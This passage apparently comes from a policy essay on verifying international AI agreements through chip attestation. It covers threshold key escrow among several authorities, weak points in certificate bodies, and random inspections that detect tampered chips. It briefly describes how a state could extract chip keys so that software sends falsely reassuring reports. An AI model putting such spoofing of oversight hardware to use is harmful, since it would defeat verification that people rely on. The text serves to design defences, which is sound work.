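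If two rival powers each hosted one LA, the government hosting the third would come under heavy pressure from both. A larger group would be safer. With five LAs and a threshold of three, the same method needs ten parts, and each LA holds the seeds for six. Each entry would take about 200 bytes, so the entries for 100,000 chips would take about 20 megabytes, which is still trivial for a server.

The PCA and the RA would remain weak points, because the PCA could refuse to supply the request hash and the RA could refuse to supply the enrollment certificate. Each could store encrypted copies of its records abroad, so that the panel could open a case without its help. The power to change the rules on a chip needs similar protection. Petrie and colleagues suggest that control over these rules could belong to anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states.

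A state could also attack the chips themselves. If its engineers extracted a chip's keys, ordinary software could use them to send reassuring reports while the chip did something else. The verifier would notice if the chip and the software both used the same certificate, but not if the software took the chip's place. Ansari argues that hardware for this purpose does not have to be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves evidence that inspectors can find.

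Inspectors would then need to examine enough chips to detect tampering. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes checking the locations and owners of random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction, and inspectors could look for tampering on the same visits. If someone had altered 1 percent of the chips in a cluster, a random sample of 300 would include at least one altered chip about 95 percent of the time. The inspectors would pick chips by serial number, so they wouldn't need to unmask any report.
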